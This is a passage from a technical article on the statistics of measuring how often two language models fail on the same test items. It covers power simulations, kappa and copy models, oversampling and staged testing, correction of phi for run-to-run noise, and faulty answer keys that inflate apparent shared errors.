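both_right  = 1 - p_A - p_B + J

passes = 0
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw n items, each from the four outcomes above
    count the items that both models get wrong
    upper = exact one-sided 95% limit for the joint error rate
    if upper < budget:
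        passes = passes + 1

power = passes / 10,000
```

The team should run this at several plausible values of phi, including some above zero, and also with the joint error rate exactly at the budget. At the budget, the share of passes is the risk of a wrong pass and shouldn't exceed 5%. With 1,000 items, 10% error rates and a 2% budget, the share of passes would be about 79% for a phi of 0, 31% for a phi of 0.05 and 4% at the budget.

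The simulation should match the planned study closely. If the items come from passages with five questions each, it should draw whole passages, with joint errors that cluster within them. If the analysis will use a bootstrap interval, the simulation should calculate one in each round. The correlation and the amount of clustering are still guesses, but a small pilot study can at least show whether they are roughly right.

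Ready-made power tools may not calculate the sample size needed to measure shared errors. *evalci* calculates how many items are needed to detect a difference in accuracy, either by formula or by simulation. The simulation has a setting for how strongly shared difficulty links the two models' results, but it still calculates power for the accuracy difference. A test set can be large enough to show a clear difference in accuracy and still be far too small to show how often the two models fail together.

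A simulation run after data collection can still show which correlations a study was able to detect. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), a study of 79 language models on 80 shared items, used 10,000 such simulations to estimate power for a range of possible effects. This is more useful than estimating power at the observed effect, which almost restates the p-value and will generally look low after a non-significant result.

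### The copy model and the 1,000-trial rule

Klein and colleagues built a different simulation for planning studies that use kappa. For each item, the second model copies the first one's right/wrong result with probability $c$. Otherwise it gets the item right or wrong independently, at its own error rate.

If both models have 10% error rates and $c$ is 0.22, then in 1,000 items the second model copies about 220 results, of which 22 are errors. On the other 780 items, the models share about 8 errors by chance. The total is 30 joint errors, as in the running table.

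When the error rates are equal, kappa is exactly $c$. Write $e$ for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The models agree on every copied item and on a share $e$ of the rest, so

$$\kappa = \frac{c+(1-c)e-e}{1-e} = \frac{c(1-e)}{1-e} = c$$

When the error rates differ, with $p_A$ for the model that supplies the copied results and $p_B$ for the copier's overall error rate, kappa becomes

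$$\kappa = c \times \frac{2p_A(1-p_A)}{p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A)}$$

If A has a 5% error rate and B a 20% error rate, the second factor is 0.41 when B copies from A and 1.39 when A copies from B. The factor is 1 whenever the copied model is wrong half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that, when several models are compared with people, the people get about half the items right. Kappa would then equal the copied share whatever a model's accuracy.

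The copy model can reproduce any two-by-two table with a positive correlation, so it is usable even if neither model really copies the other. In it, $c$ is B's error rate on the items A gets wrong minus B's error rate on the items A gets right (30% minus 7.8% in the running table). The published recipe copies a fixed share of the trials in every simulated study, but in real samples that share varies. With 75% accuracy and a kappa of 0.5, fixing the share makes the standard error about 13% too small. Deciding separately for each item whether to copy avoids the problem.

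Klein and colleagues found that with 400 trials and a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was 0.2 wide, which is about the size of the difference between people and image models reported in earlier work. As a rule of thumb, they recommend at least 1,000 trials per model and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

With 1,000 trials and a kappa of 0.5, the large-sample formula gives an interval about 0.12 wide at 75% accuracy, 0.18 at 90% and 0.54 at 99%. The 1,000-trial rule works well for vision experiments, where researchers can distort the images until accuracy falls to 75%. An operator of accurate models who made the items harder would be measuring something different, because the error correlation on harder items may differ from the correlation on ordinary inputs.

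Klein and colleagues' reanalysis of a benchmark of 52 image models shows that typical sample sizes fall far short. The benchmark used 17 kinds of image distortion, with 160 to 640 images per condition and usually four to six human observers. When Klein and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times, repeating the whole averaging procedure each time, the intervals for neighbouring models overlapped.

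The resampled rankings were still fairly similar to the original, with an average Kendall's tau (a measure of rank agreement) of 0.88. Klein and colleagues interpret this as 88% of model pairs keeping their order, but tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, so the correct figure is 94%. Most of the ranking is therefore stable, and the uncertainty is mainly about models that are close together.

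They also examined Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour. Brain-Score doesn't store results for individual trials, so they used the copy model to approximate the intervals and assumed that each model's accuracy was in the middle of its possible range. The top model was clearly first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

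These comparisons may slightly overstate the uncertainty. Models that classify the same images share some sampling error, so two models can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap. Resampling the difference between them would be a more sensitive test.

### Running the second model only on the first one's errors

A joint error requires A to be wrong, so B doesn't need to attempt the items that A gets right. If A has a 10% error rate on 1,000 items, testing B only on A's errors takes 1,100 runs (1,000 of A and 100 of B) instead of 2,000. The estimate of the joint error rate is just as precise as with all 2,000 runs.

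This design estimates B's error rate on the items A got wrong. Multiplying that rate by A's error rate gives the joint error rate. The design can't estimate B's overall error rate, which is needed to calculate phi and kappa and to compare the joint error rate with the product rule. The team can estimate these by also running B on a random sample of the items A got right. If it samples 200 of 900 such items, each counts as 4.5 items in the reconstructed two-by-two table.

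The savings are largest when B is expensive to run and A is accurate. If A has a 1% error rate, collecting 83 errors takes about 8,300 runs of A but only 83 of B. But someone still has to establish the correct answers to all 8,300 items, so the design saves little if human grading costs more than running the models.

It can also introduce bias if A's answers vary between runs, because some of the selected items will be ones that A usually gets right but happened to miss. A's error rate must therefore come from the original run, since a second run on only the selected items would understate it.

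### Oversampling hard items

A team can also find joint errors faster by including more items likely to cause them, then weighting the results to restore the original mix. Suppose 10% of an operator's queries are of a hard type with a joint error rate of 8%, and the other 90% have a joint error rate of 0.22%. The overall rate is about 1%.

| | 1,000 random items | 500 hard and 500 easy items |
|---|---|---|
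| Expected joint errors | 10 | 41 |
| Unweighted estimate | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Weighted estimate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Standard error of the weighted estimate | 0.31 points | 0.23 points |

The weighted estimate of the joint error rate on ordinary queries is 0.1 times the joint error rate on hard items plus 0.9 times the rate on easy ones. It is about as precise as an estimate from nearly 2,000 random items. Without the weights, the result would describe a mix of queries that the operator never receives. The team also has to weight all four cells of the table before calculating phi.

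The savings can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few kinds of item. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, note that estimating a failure rate of 0.001% with a standard error of 0.0001% takes about 10 million random runs. Two independent models that each fail on about 0.3% of items would both fail on about 0.001% of items. The team generated around 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing names and numbers, and found that a few values caused most failures. For one model on one problem, 82% of the failures involved the fraction 2/7.

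The method starts with random inputs, shifts the sampling towards values that appear in failures, and repeats this several times. It then draws a final sample and weights each failure by its original probability divided by its new one. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem. For Qwen2.5-Math on another problem, the saving was only 3.7-fold when each answer was the majority answer from four runs, and 16-fold with 16 runs. The study excluded model-problem combinations with too few failures to analyse, so these figures don't cover the hardest cases.

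The weighted estimate is unbiased only if every input that can cause a failure has some chance of selection. Kim, Gu and colleagues guarantee this by mixing some ordinary sampling into the new distribution. The same estimator can measure joint errors by counting an item only when both models fail. But a sampler trained on A's most common failures could miss most of the joint errors if B shares mainly A's unusual failures.

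A large weight can also make the estimate unstable. In the example with hard and easy queries, one joint error on an easy query adds 0.18 percentage points to the estimate, nine times as much as one on a hard query. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the variance grows when a few failures carry most of the weight, and that a sample of feasible size can miss failures that the altered sampling rarely produces. The estimate may therefore be low, with a narrow interval, just because the sample doesn't yet include a heavily weighted failure.

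*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides the inputs into groups and samples from each, favouring the inputs within each group that seem most likely to cause errors. Sampling from every group protects against a poor guess about which inputs are difficult. Choosing only errors would be ideal, but it would require knowing the answers in advance.

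### Testing in stages

A team can test items in batches and stop once the result is clear. But each look at the data gives a pair of models whose errors are too correlated another chance to pass.

If the budget is 2% and the team applies a 5% test once, after all 1,000 items, a pair of models exactly at the budget wrongly passes about 4% of the time. If the team instead applies the test after every 200 items and stops at the first pass, the risk rises to about 10%.

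The remedy is a stricter test at each look. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses Pocock's method, which applies the same threshold at every look and keeps the overall false-positive rate at the chosen level. The team must fix the number of looks in advance. With five looks and an overall one-sided level of 5%, each test uses a level of about 1.7%.

In the example, this correction reduces the risk of a wrong pass to about 3%, but it also makes a good pair less likely to pass. If the errors are independent, the staged study uses about 780 items on average instead of 1,000, but its power is 64% instead of 79%. To restore the power, the study would have to allow for more than 1,000 items if the early looks are inconclusive.

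Arviv and colleagues tested their approach on results for 206 vision-language models. Stopping once the interval for a model's score narrowed to plus or minus 2.5 points reduced the evaluation needed by 80%. Their other rules include stopping when the difference between two models lies within an equivalence margin and stopping when a study is unlikely to succeed. A study of shared errors can use both, but the equivalence rule requires the whole corrected interval to lie below the margin.

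These savings apply to average scores, and joint errors accumulate much more slowly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI tests, notes that the savings from staged testing depend on how hard the decision is. A pair of models far below its margin can pass early, while a pair near the margin will need almost the full sample.

*Sequential Accuracy in Parameter Estimation for Population Correlation Coefficients* describes adding data until the confidence interval is narrow enough. This approach needs extra care when errors are rare. If a study has found no joint errors, its calculated standard error is zero, so a naive rule would stop it immediately. Using exact confidence limits and requiring a minimum number of items prevents this.

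Stopping a staged study early makes its estimate of the joint error rate too low on average. With the corrected thresholds in the example, a pair can pass after 400 items only if it has no more than two joint errors, so a pair with a true rate of 1% that passes at that point will have an observed rate of 0.5% or less. The guarantee on the decision to pass still holds, but anyone who needs the rate itself should test more items or use an estimate that corrects for the stopping rule.

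Combining staged testing with oversampling requires a method designed for both. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that intervals from adaptive item selection may fail if a team checks them repeatedly and uses the results to decide when to stop. Some newer methods remain valid however often the team checks. Without such a method, the simplest safe choice is to fix the mix of hard and easy items, the number of checks and the threshold in advance, and to simulate the whole plan before testing starts.

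## Why one run per item can mislead

Seeing model B catch or miss one of model A's errors is not enough to tell whether B is a good checker or shares A's blind spots. At the 5% significance level, one catch rules out only that B misses more than 95% of A's errors, and one miss rules out only that it misses fewer than 5%.

In the running table, B misses 30% of A's errors, where independence predicts 10%. A single miss is three times as likely at the 30% rate as at the 10% rate, so it is some evidence that the errors are shared. A single catch is very weak evidence of independence, because it is only 1.3 times as likely at the 10% rate.

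If model B catches one of model A's mistakes in a single run, that doesn't show how B would do on other items, or even whether it would catch the same mistake again. Testing more items reduces the first uncertainty but not the second. When each model runs only once per item, the randomness in its answers pulls phi, the correlation between the two models' errors, towards zero, and adding items doesn't correct this.

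### How run-to-run noise lowers phi

Let $a_i$ be the probability that model A gets item $i$ wrong on a single run, and $b_i$ the same probability for B. Assume that runs are independent given the item, so that once we know the item, A's result doesn't change the chance that B errs. Phi then follows in five steps:

1. Both models err on item $i$ with probability $a_i b_i$.
2. The joint error rate is the average of $a_i b_i$ over items, which equals $p_A p_B + \text{Cov}(a,b)$. The covariance is positive when the two models tend to have high error probabilities on the same items.
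3. Subtracting $p_A p_B$ and dividing by the usual square root gives $\phi = \text{Cov}(a,b)/\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$.
4. Replacing B with a second run of A gives A's *run-to-run reliability*, the correlation across items between two independent runs of the same model: $R_A = \text{Var}(a)/[p_A(1-p_A)]$.
5. Let $r$ be the correlation between $a_i$ and $b_i$ across items. Since $\text{Cov}(a,b) = r\sqrt{\text{Var}(a)\,\text{Var}(b)}$,

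$$\phi = r\,\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

The central step of this argument is that separate runs have no covariance on a fixed item, so all of the covariance between two models comes from their item probabilities. Wang uses this step to estimate noise in test scores. The argument's result is Spearman's 1904 attenuation formula, applied to right/wrong records.

Reliability is 1 if a model always passes or always fails each item, and 0 if it has the same error probability on every item, so that chance alone determines which items it fails. If $r$ is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, phi is only 0.4.

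Those numbers could come from a set of 1,000 items in which each model has about 182 weak items. Each model errs on its weak items 55% of the time and never errs on the rest, so its error rate is 10%. The models share 152 weak items. A single run of each model will produce about 46 joint errors, which gives the phi of 0.4, even though five in six of each model's weak items are also weak for the other.

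Noisier models can look almost unrelated even when their weak spots are identical. Suppose both models err 19% of the time on the same 526 items and never on the others. Each model's reliability is then 0.1, and so is phi, which is below the margin of 0.11 from the customer-query example.

Noise also makes a real correlation harder to detect. By the 7.85 formula, detecting an item-level correlation of 0.3 takes 87 items if both models are perfectly repeatable, 349 if both have a reliability of 0.5, and about 2,180 if both have a reliability of 0.2.

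A useful benchmark for phi between two models is therefore phi between two runs of the same model. In the example with 182 weak items, B errs on 46% of the items that A gets wrong, while a second run of A errs on 55% of them. Using B is only a small improvement over running A again, and you couldn't tell this from a phi of 0.4 alone.

### When single-run phi is the right quantity

If the system calls each model once per item, single-run phi is the right measure, because the noise that lowers it also lowers the number of joint failures in use. In the example, both models fail on 4.6% of items. Using the item-level correlation of 0.8 in the joint error rate formula would overstate this rate as 8.2%.

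Single-run figures are not enough when the system runs a model several times on the same item. Suppose a test suite checks every answer, so the system can try each of the two models three times and fails only if all six attempts are wrong. If the three rounds were independent, we could cube 4.6%, the rate at which both models fail in one round, and predict a failure rate of about 0.01%. The true rate is 0.42%, or 43 times higher, because an item that both models fail in the first round is usually one that both are weak on.

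Repeated checking has the same problem. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses systems that return an answer only if a verifier accepts it several times in a row. In one calculation, half of the candidate answers are wrong, and the verifier accepts 30% of the wrong ones on a given call and never rejects a right one. If its calls were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that survive five calls would be wrong. If two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, 4.7% are wrong. The wrong answers that survive the early calls are mostly those that the verifier is prone to accept, so each later call rejects a smaller share of them.

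Voting over several runs can even raise the joint error rate while making each model more accurate. Suppose both models err 70% of the time on the same tenth of items and one time in thirty on the others:

| | One run per model | Majority of three runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 10% | 8.1% |
| Joint error rate | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Phi | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Majority voting removes occasional errors on easy items, but on the hard tenth of items the wrong answer usually has the majority, so voting makes errors there more likely.

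One run per item can't show which of these things will happen. If a model's 10% error rate is spread evenly over all items, a three-run vote cuts it to 2.8%. If the model always fails the same tenth of items, voting does nothing. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that two runs per item go a long way towards separating these cases for yes/no questions. A three-run vote is certain to help if items with exactly one right answer out of two are more than twice as common as items with two wrong answers. (The model with 182 weak items doesn't meet this condition, with 90 of the first kind and 55 of the second, and a three-run vote slightly raises its error rate.)

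Liu also found a case where the ranking of two models depended on the number of runs. The models judged whether a sentence answers a question, each at a different temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its answers. When each model answered once, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2.0 was 0.86 percentage points less accurate than Llama 3.1-8B at temperature 0.2. After a vote over five runs, Phi-4-mini was 1.04 points more accurate.

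An operator who plans to use votes or retries should therefore run the whole planned procedure on each item and measure the joint errors. The item-level correlation instead measures whether two models tend to fail on the same items.

### Correcting phi for noise

Estimating the item-level correlation takes at least two runs of each model on every item:

1. Calculate phi between A's two runs. This is the estimate of $R_A$. Do the same for B.
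2. Calculate phi for each of the four pairings of a run of A with a run of B, and average them.
3. Divide that average by $\sqrt{R_A R_B}$.

Suppose models A and B are each run twice on the same 1,000 items. Each model errs on 100 items in each run, and on 55 items in both of its runs. The correlation between a model's two runs, its reliability, is then (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.5. If the four pairings of an A run with a B run average 46 joint errors, phi between the models is (0.046 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.4. Because both models have a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

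With more than two runs per model, the calculation for reliability should use every pair of different runs and never pair a run with itself. If A errs on $c$ of its $K$ runs on an item, the estimate of $a_i^2$ is

$$\frac{c(c-1)}{K(K-1)}$$

The more obvious estimate, $(c/K)^2$, counts each run as agreeing with itself, so it makes the model look more repeatable than it is. Adding items doesn't reduce this bias. Wang tested a similar correction on 500 mathematics problems, with five answers to each. Without the correction, the estimate of how much the difference between two models varied from problem to problem was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

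A team that has averaged $K$ runs per item needs the reliability of the average, which the Spearman–Brown formula gives as $KR/[1+(K-1)R]$, where $R$ is the reliability of one run. If $R$ is 0.5, the average of two runs has a reliability of 0.67 and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.91. Using $R$ to correct a correlation between averages would overcorrect it.

The division in step 3 gives unstable results when reliability is low. With 500 items, 10% error rates and a true reliability of 0.1, the reliability estimate has a standard error of about 0.06. If phi between the models is 0.05, the corrected correlation is 0.31 when both reliability estimates are 0.16, but rises to an impossible 1.25 when both are 0.04.

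In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two scores of how hard an image is for a neural network to learn, within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. The network had been trained twice from different random seeds. The corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

Li and Ni also prove that, under fairly general conditions, the corrected value has an infinite mean squared error even when separate runs are used for the correlation and for the reliabilities, because an estimated reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Capping impossible values at 1 can still leave a larger error than making no correction. In one of their simulations, with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, the mean squared error was 0.52 with capping and 0.12 with no correction.

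Their alternative is to correct the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper confidence limits for the reliabilities instead of the estimates. In the same simulation, this procedure left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time and did no worse than never correcting. With 500 units, it corrected the correlation most of the time and cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

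The confidence limits assume that noise is normally distributed and equally large on every item, and right/wrong records don't meet all of these assumptions. A model's results have no noise on an item it always passes, but a lot on an item it passes half the time. The first part of the rule is still easy to apply. Fisher's exact test on a model's own two runs shows whether its reliability is clearly above zero. If it isn't, the team should report phi uncorrected. If it is, a bootstrap that keeps all of an item's runs together gives an interval for the corrected phi.

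### How repeatable real models are

Whether this matters in practice depends on reliability, and measured values vary widely. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times with each of three versions of the prompt, for 52,500 judgments in all. On the easier part of the benchmark, reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. They calculated reliability separately for right and wrong answers, so it reflects real differences between items in how often a judge errs.

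By the design-effect formula, ten repeated verdicts on an item with a reliability of 0.50 to 0.93 provide only as much information as 1.81 to 1.07 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would provide no more than two independent verdicts would. The judge's size had no obvious effect on reliability. With the benchmark's own prompt, the smallest judge had the highest reliability, at 0.885, and the next smallest had the lowest, at 0.503. Those reliabilities limit phi between the two judges to at most 0.67, even if they find exactly the same items hard.

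Zhang and Martinez also tested a common statistical model for estimating a judge's error rates without human labels. The model treats repeated verdicts as independent once the true label is known. In all 42 settings, its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the rate calculated from human labels, and it underestimated the judges' total error. When a judge repeats the same mistake ten times, the model counts that consistency as evidence of accuracy.

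Their replacement, a beta-binomial model, lets each item have its own error probability and adds one parameter for the correlation between verdicts. On the easier part of the benchmark, its intervals contained the true rate of wrong acceptances in about 90% of settings. The model needs at least five verdicts per item without known labels, but Han shows that two are enough to estimate the correlation when the answers are known to be wrong. The requirements differ because pairs of verdicts on known wrong answers show directly how often the verifier errs twice. Without labels, two matching verdicts could be two errors or two correct judgments. Studies of shared errors use items with known answers, so two runs per item are enough.

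Han's evidence for this comes only from simulated data. With 4,000 simulated errors, two verdicts per error and a true correlation of 0.30, the estimate was 0.274. That is about 1.6 standard errors too low, which could easily happen by chance.

In training, the reliability of grading affects how much a model can learn from a group of attempts. Xin (2026), *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied a training method that generates several answers to each prompt and grades them automatically. Across 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, grading errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56), so eight gradings are worth about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and close to zero for answers with units of measurement.

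As Xin notes, independent grading errors would also produce this correlation if some prompts are harder to grade than others. The correlation therefore doesn't show that one error makes another more likely on the same prompt. Reliability arises the same way in the derivation, where runs are independent given the item and only the item probabilities vary.

For numerical estimates, repeatability can be even higher. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, where 15 models made order-of-magnitude guesses, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906 across items. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. For single answers from two different models, the correlation was 0.591.

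Those two figures provide a check on the attenuation formula. Dividing 0.591 by 0.906 gives an item-level correlation of 0.65, which is consistent with the study's direct estimate when extreme items are given less influence.

| Source | Repeated runs | Reliability | What the runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | 10 verdicts per item | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.8 to 1.1 |
| Xin | 8 graded answers per prompt | 0.53 | 1.7 |
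| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 estimates per item | 0.91 | 1.1 |

Li and Hai's committee models, which repeated their votes almost exactly, are at the top of this range. Wang's results suggest something nearer the bottom for ordinary benchmarks. Wang found that the probability of a right answer varies from question to question roughly as a Beta($p$, $1-p$) distribution, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. That distribution implies a reliability of exactly 0.5, whatever the accuracy. (Wang fitted it to the pooled answers of models with similar accuracy, and a single model may well be more repeatable than the pool.)

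Reliability also depends on settings such as temperature. In comparisons of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, variation between questions added more noise than variation between runs at temperature 0.2, and the reverse was true at 0.8. Changing the temperature can therefore change phi between two models even if the same items remain hard for each model.

### Dividing a budget between items and runs

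A fixed budget can buy many items with one run each, or fewer items with several. For an average score, or a difference between two scores, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(D + \frac{P}{K}\right)$$

Suppose there are $N$ items and $K$ runs per item, with variance $D$ between items and $P$ between runs. If new items take no work beyond the runs themselves, one run per item is always best, because each new item averages out both kinds of noise. If preparing an item takes as much work as $c$ runs, the best $K$ is about $\sqrt{cP/D}$.

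Wang measured both variances for comparisons between models. On the 500 mathematics problems, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half of the run part, so $P/D$ is at least 4. For two training runs of a software agent that started from the same checkpoint, the item part was about one sixth of the run part, so $P/D$ is about 36. If preparing an item costs as much as one run, the mathematics problems need at least two runs per item and the software agent needs about six. If it costs as much as 25 runs, the mathematics problems need at least ten runs per item and the software agent needs about thirty.

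When no more items can be added, extra runs are the only way to gain precision. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, averaging over many runs reduced the standard error of a difference between two models from 4 percentage points to between 1 and 2.

These ratios are large partly because models fail on the same items. Difficulty that both models share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the models have equal error rates, a reliability of $R$ and an item-level correlation of $r$, the ratio of item variance to run variance is $R(1-r)/(1-R)$. With $R$ at 0.5, the ratio of less than one quarter on the mathematics problems implies that $r$ is above 0.75, and a higher $R$ would imply a higher $r$. So the measurements that favor repeated runs for comparing models are also evidence that the models have much the same weaknesses.

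Shared difficulty doesn't cancel in a joint error rate, so Wang's ratios can't be used to plan a study of shared errors. The best split also changes because $K$ runs of A and $K$ runs of B on the same item give $K^2$ pairings. The next table shows the standard error of the joint error rate, in percentage points, for a budget of 2,000 runs of each model when both have 10% error rates. The joint error rate is 4.6% in the first two columns of results and 1.9% in the last, which uses the example with 526 shared weak items.

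| Items and runs | Reliability 1 | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 items, 1 run each | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 items, 2 runs each | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 400 items, 5 runs each | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 200 items, 10 runs each | 1.48 | 0.84 | 0.23 |

If a model is fully repeatable, a second run per item adds no information and halves the number of items that a fixed total number of runs can cover. For very noisy models, about five runs per item is best. At a reliability of 0.5, using two runs per item reduces precision by only 8% and makes it possible to estimate reliability, which a single run does not. Two runs per item is therefore a sensible default when the models' repeatability is unknown.

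Another way to estimate reliability is to rerun each model only on the items it got wrong. If model A errs on 100 of 1,000 items and errs again on 55 of those 100, its reliability is (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.5. This takes 100 extra runs instead of 1,000 and is nearly as precise. The 10% error rate has to come from the first run, as before.

Some questions need many runs per item, however many items there are. An item that a model fails five times out of five may still have an error probability as low as 55%, and 50 failures out of 50 only raise that limit to 94%. Han simulated a verifier that always accepts 10% of wrong answers and another that accepts the same 10% with probability 0.97. The two were hardly distinguishable with five verdicts per answer, but could be told apart with 50. The difference matters because repeated checking would eventually remove every error with the second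 verifier but not with the first. An operator should therefore put more of the budget into runs to find out whether retries will eventually succeed, and more into items to estimate phi.

### When repeated runs are not independent

Every formula in this section assumes that separate runs are independent given the item. Calling the model twice doesn't guarantee this, because the server may store the first answer and return it again. The second run then contains no new information, and reliability appears to be 1.

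Setting the temperature to zero has a similar effect, because the model then picks its most likely token at every step. If the system in use also runs at temperature zero, a reliability near 1 is correct. But if it samples at temperature 1, the test at zero measures different behaviour, and a team could wrongly conclude that retries are useless.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a model will repeat its answers exactly. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports tests in which a language model judged partial solutions to arithmetic problems at temperature zero through a shared commercial service. When the researchers repeated the judgments within the same session, the two rankings of the candidate solutions had a median correlation of 0.40, but their plan required 0.90. In a second campaign, they sent identical requests a day later and got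 an agreement of 0.78 instead of the required 0.99.

The main technical reason repeated runs differ is that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly change the arithmetic inside the model. A tiny change can alter the answer when two options are nearly tied, as many of Zhu and Zhang's candidates were, so right/wrong results on ordinary questions would probably be more stable. When Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server, with software designed to prevent batch effects, heavy traffic still raised disagreement 8.4-fold. Reliability measured on a quiet server may therefore be too high for a busy one. The provider can also change the model behind a fixed name, so runs from different months may come from different models.

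Runs can also be dependent because they share settings. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, each run put copies of one model into teams, and some models used an older prompt in some runs and a revised one in others. The researchers subtracted the model's average error on each item from each answer's error, then correlated the remainders between teammates. For one model the correlation was 0.65, which looks like strong dependence between copies that had not yet communicated.

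The cause was the prompt, since all members of a team had the same version. When that version pushed answers above the item's overall average, it did so for the whole team. Once the researchers measured each error against the average for its own item and run, the correlations between teammates were close to zero for every model.

The same thing happens with right/wrong answers. Suppose a model fails an item 20% of the time with one prompt and 60% with another, and each session uses one of the two prompts at random. Two runs both fail 20% of the time if they are in the same session, compared with 16% if they are in separate sessions. Results within a session therefore have a correlation of 0.17 on that item, even though the model samples every answer independently.

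Shared settings can inflate phi between different models too. If a study gives both A and B the same randomly drawn prompt for each item, an unclear prompt can make both fail, and step 2 of the derivation then misses part of the covariance. Li and Ni had a similar problem with their image scores. Two scores from the same training run shared that run's noise, and their errors had a correlation of 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of about that size raised the estimated correlation by 0.15. Li and Ni avoided the problem by taking the two scores from different training runs.

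For language models, the equivalent is to pair a run of A with a run of B that used a separately drawn prompt. This pairing is right for estimating whether the models have the same weak spots. But if the system gives both models the same prompt, the extra joint failures from the shared prompt are real, and an estimate of the joint error rate should include them.

Before collecting any runs, the team should list the settings that will vary in use, such as the prompt wording or the order of the options, and sample them again for every run. Liu did this in one experiment by changing the wording of the question on every call, which keeps the calls independent given the item. Settings that will stay fixed in use should also stay fixed in the test. If the system might run in two ways, for instance with and without worked examples in the prompt, Li and Ni advise analysing each separately, because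 an average of the two may not describe either one.

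## Ruling out grading faults and shared difficulty

Two models can appear to fail together when neither has made a mistake. If an item's answer key is wrong, or the grader rejects correct answers because of their format, the grader marks every correct model wrong on that item. In the two-by-two table, this looks the same as a shared blind spot.

Suppose two models err independently, each with a true error rate of 5%, and 2% of the items have keys that no answer can match. In 1,000 items, the grader marks both models wrong on the 20 items with bad keys, and both are really wrong on about 2.5 of the other 980. Each model's measured error rate is 6.9%, so

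$$\phi = \frac{0.0225 - 0.069^2}{0.069 \times 0.931} \approx 0.28$$

The true phi is zero, and about nine in ten of the measured joint errors are false. The damage is worse for more accurate models:

| True error rate of each model | True joint error rate | Measured joint error rate | Measured phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.0% | 10.8% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.2% | 0.28 |
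| 1% | 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.66 |

In the customer-query example, where each model has a 10% error rate and the budget is 2%, wrong answer keys on 2% of items would be enough to make a pair with independent errors fail.

Random grading mistakes pull phi towards zero, but wrong answer keys affect every model at once and usually push phi up. If a wrong key matches a mistake that both models make, the grader marks both right, which hides the joint error.

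Such faults are common. Stanford AI Lab divides them into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a grader that expects "4" and rejects "$4.00". Human annotators found 88 invalid questions among 997 in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before revision and the second-highest afterwards.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A fault that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but it still affects phi.

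### The 17 questions that 67 models failed

*When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, June 2026) reports results for 67 models from 21 providers. Chen wanted to know the *all-wrong rate*, the share of items that every model in a pool gets wrong. A system that returns one model's answer can't be right on those items, whether it chooses the answer by vote or picks a model for each question.

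The main evidence came from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A program graded the models by comparing each final answer with the key. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 questions, an all-wrong rate of 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The hidden-score model behind latent correlation predicted 2.1%, and Chen took the difference as evidence of a common failure that pairwise correlations miss.

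Chen tried replacing the average correlation with a separate one for each pair of models, and also tried a different type of hidden-score model. Neither change affected the prediction much. The gap grew as the pool grew, which is what a failure common to all models would produce. Chen also found similar failures in harder maths problems, in programming problems, and in science questions from a test called GPQA that the models had to answer without seeing the options.

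Chen's September 2026 audit, published on an updated project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), traced all 17 MATH-500 failures to evaluation errors, 16 of them grading defects and one a truncated answer. Some answer keys read "x=5" or "864 inches²", which no response could match.

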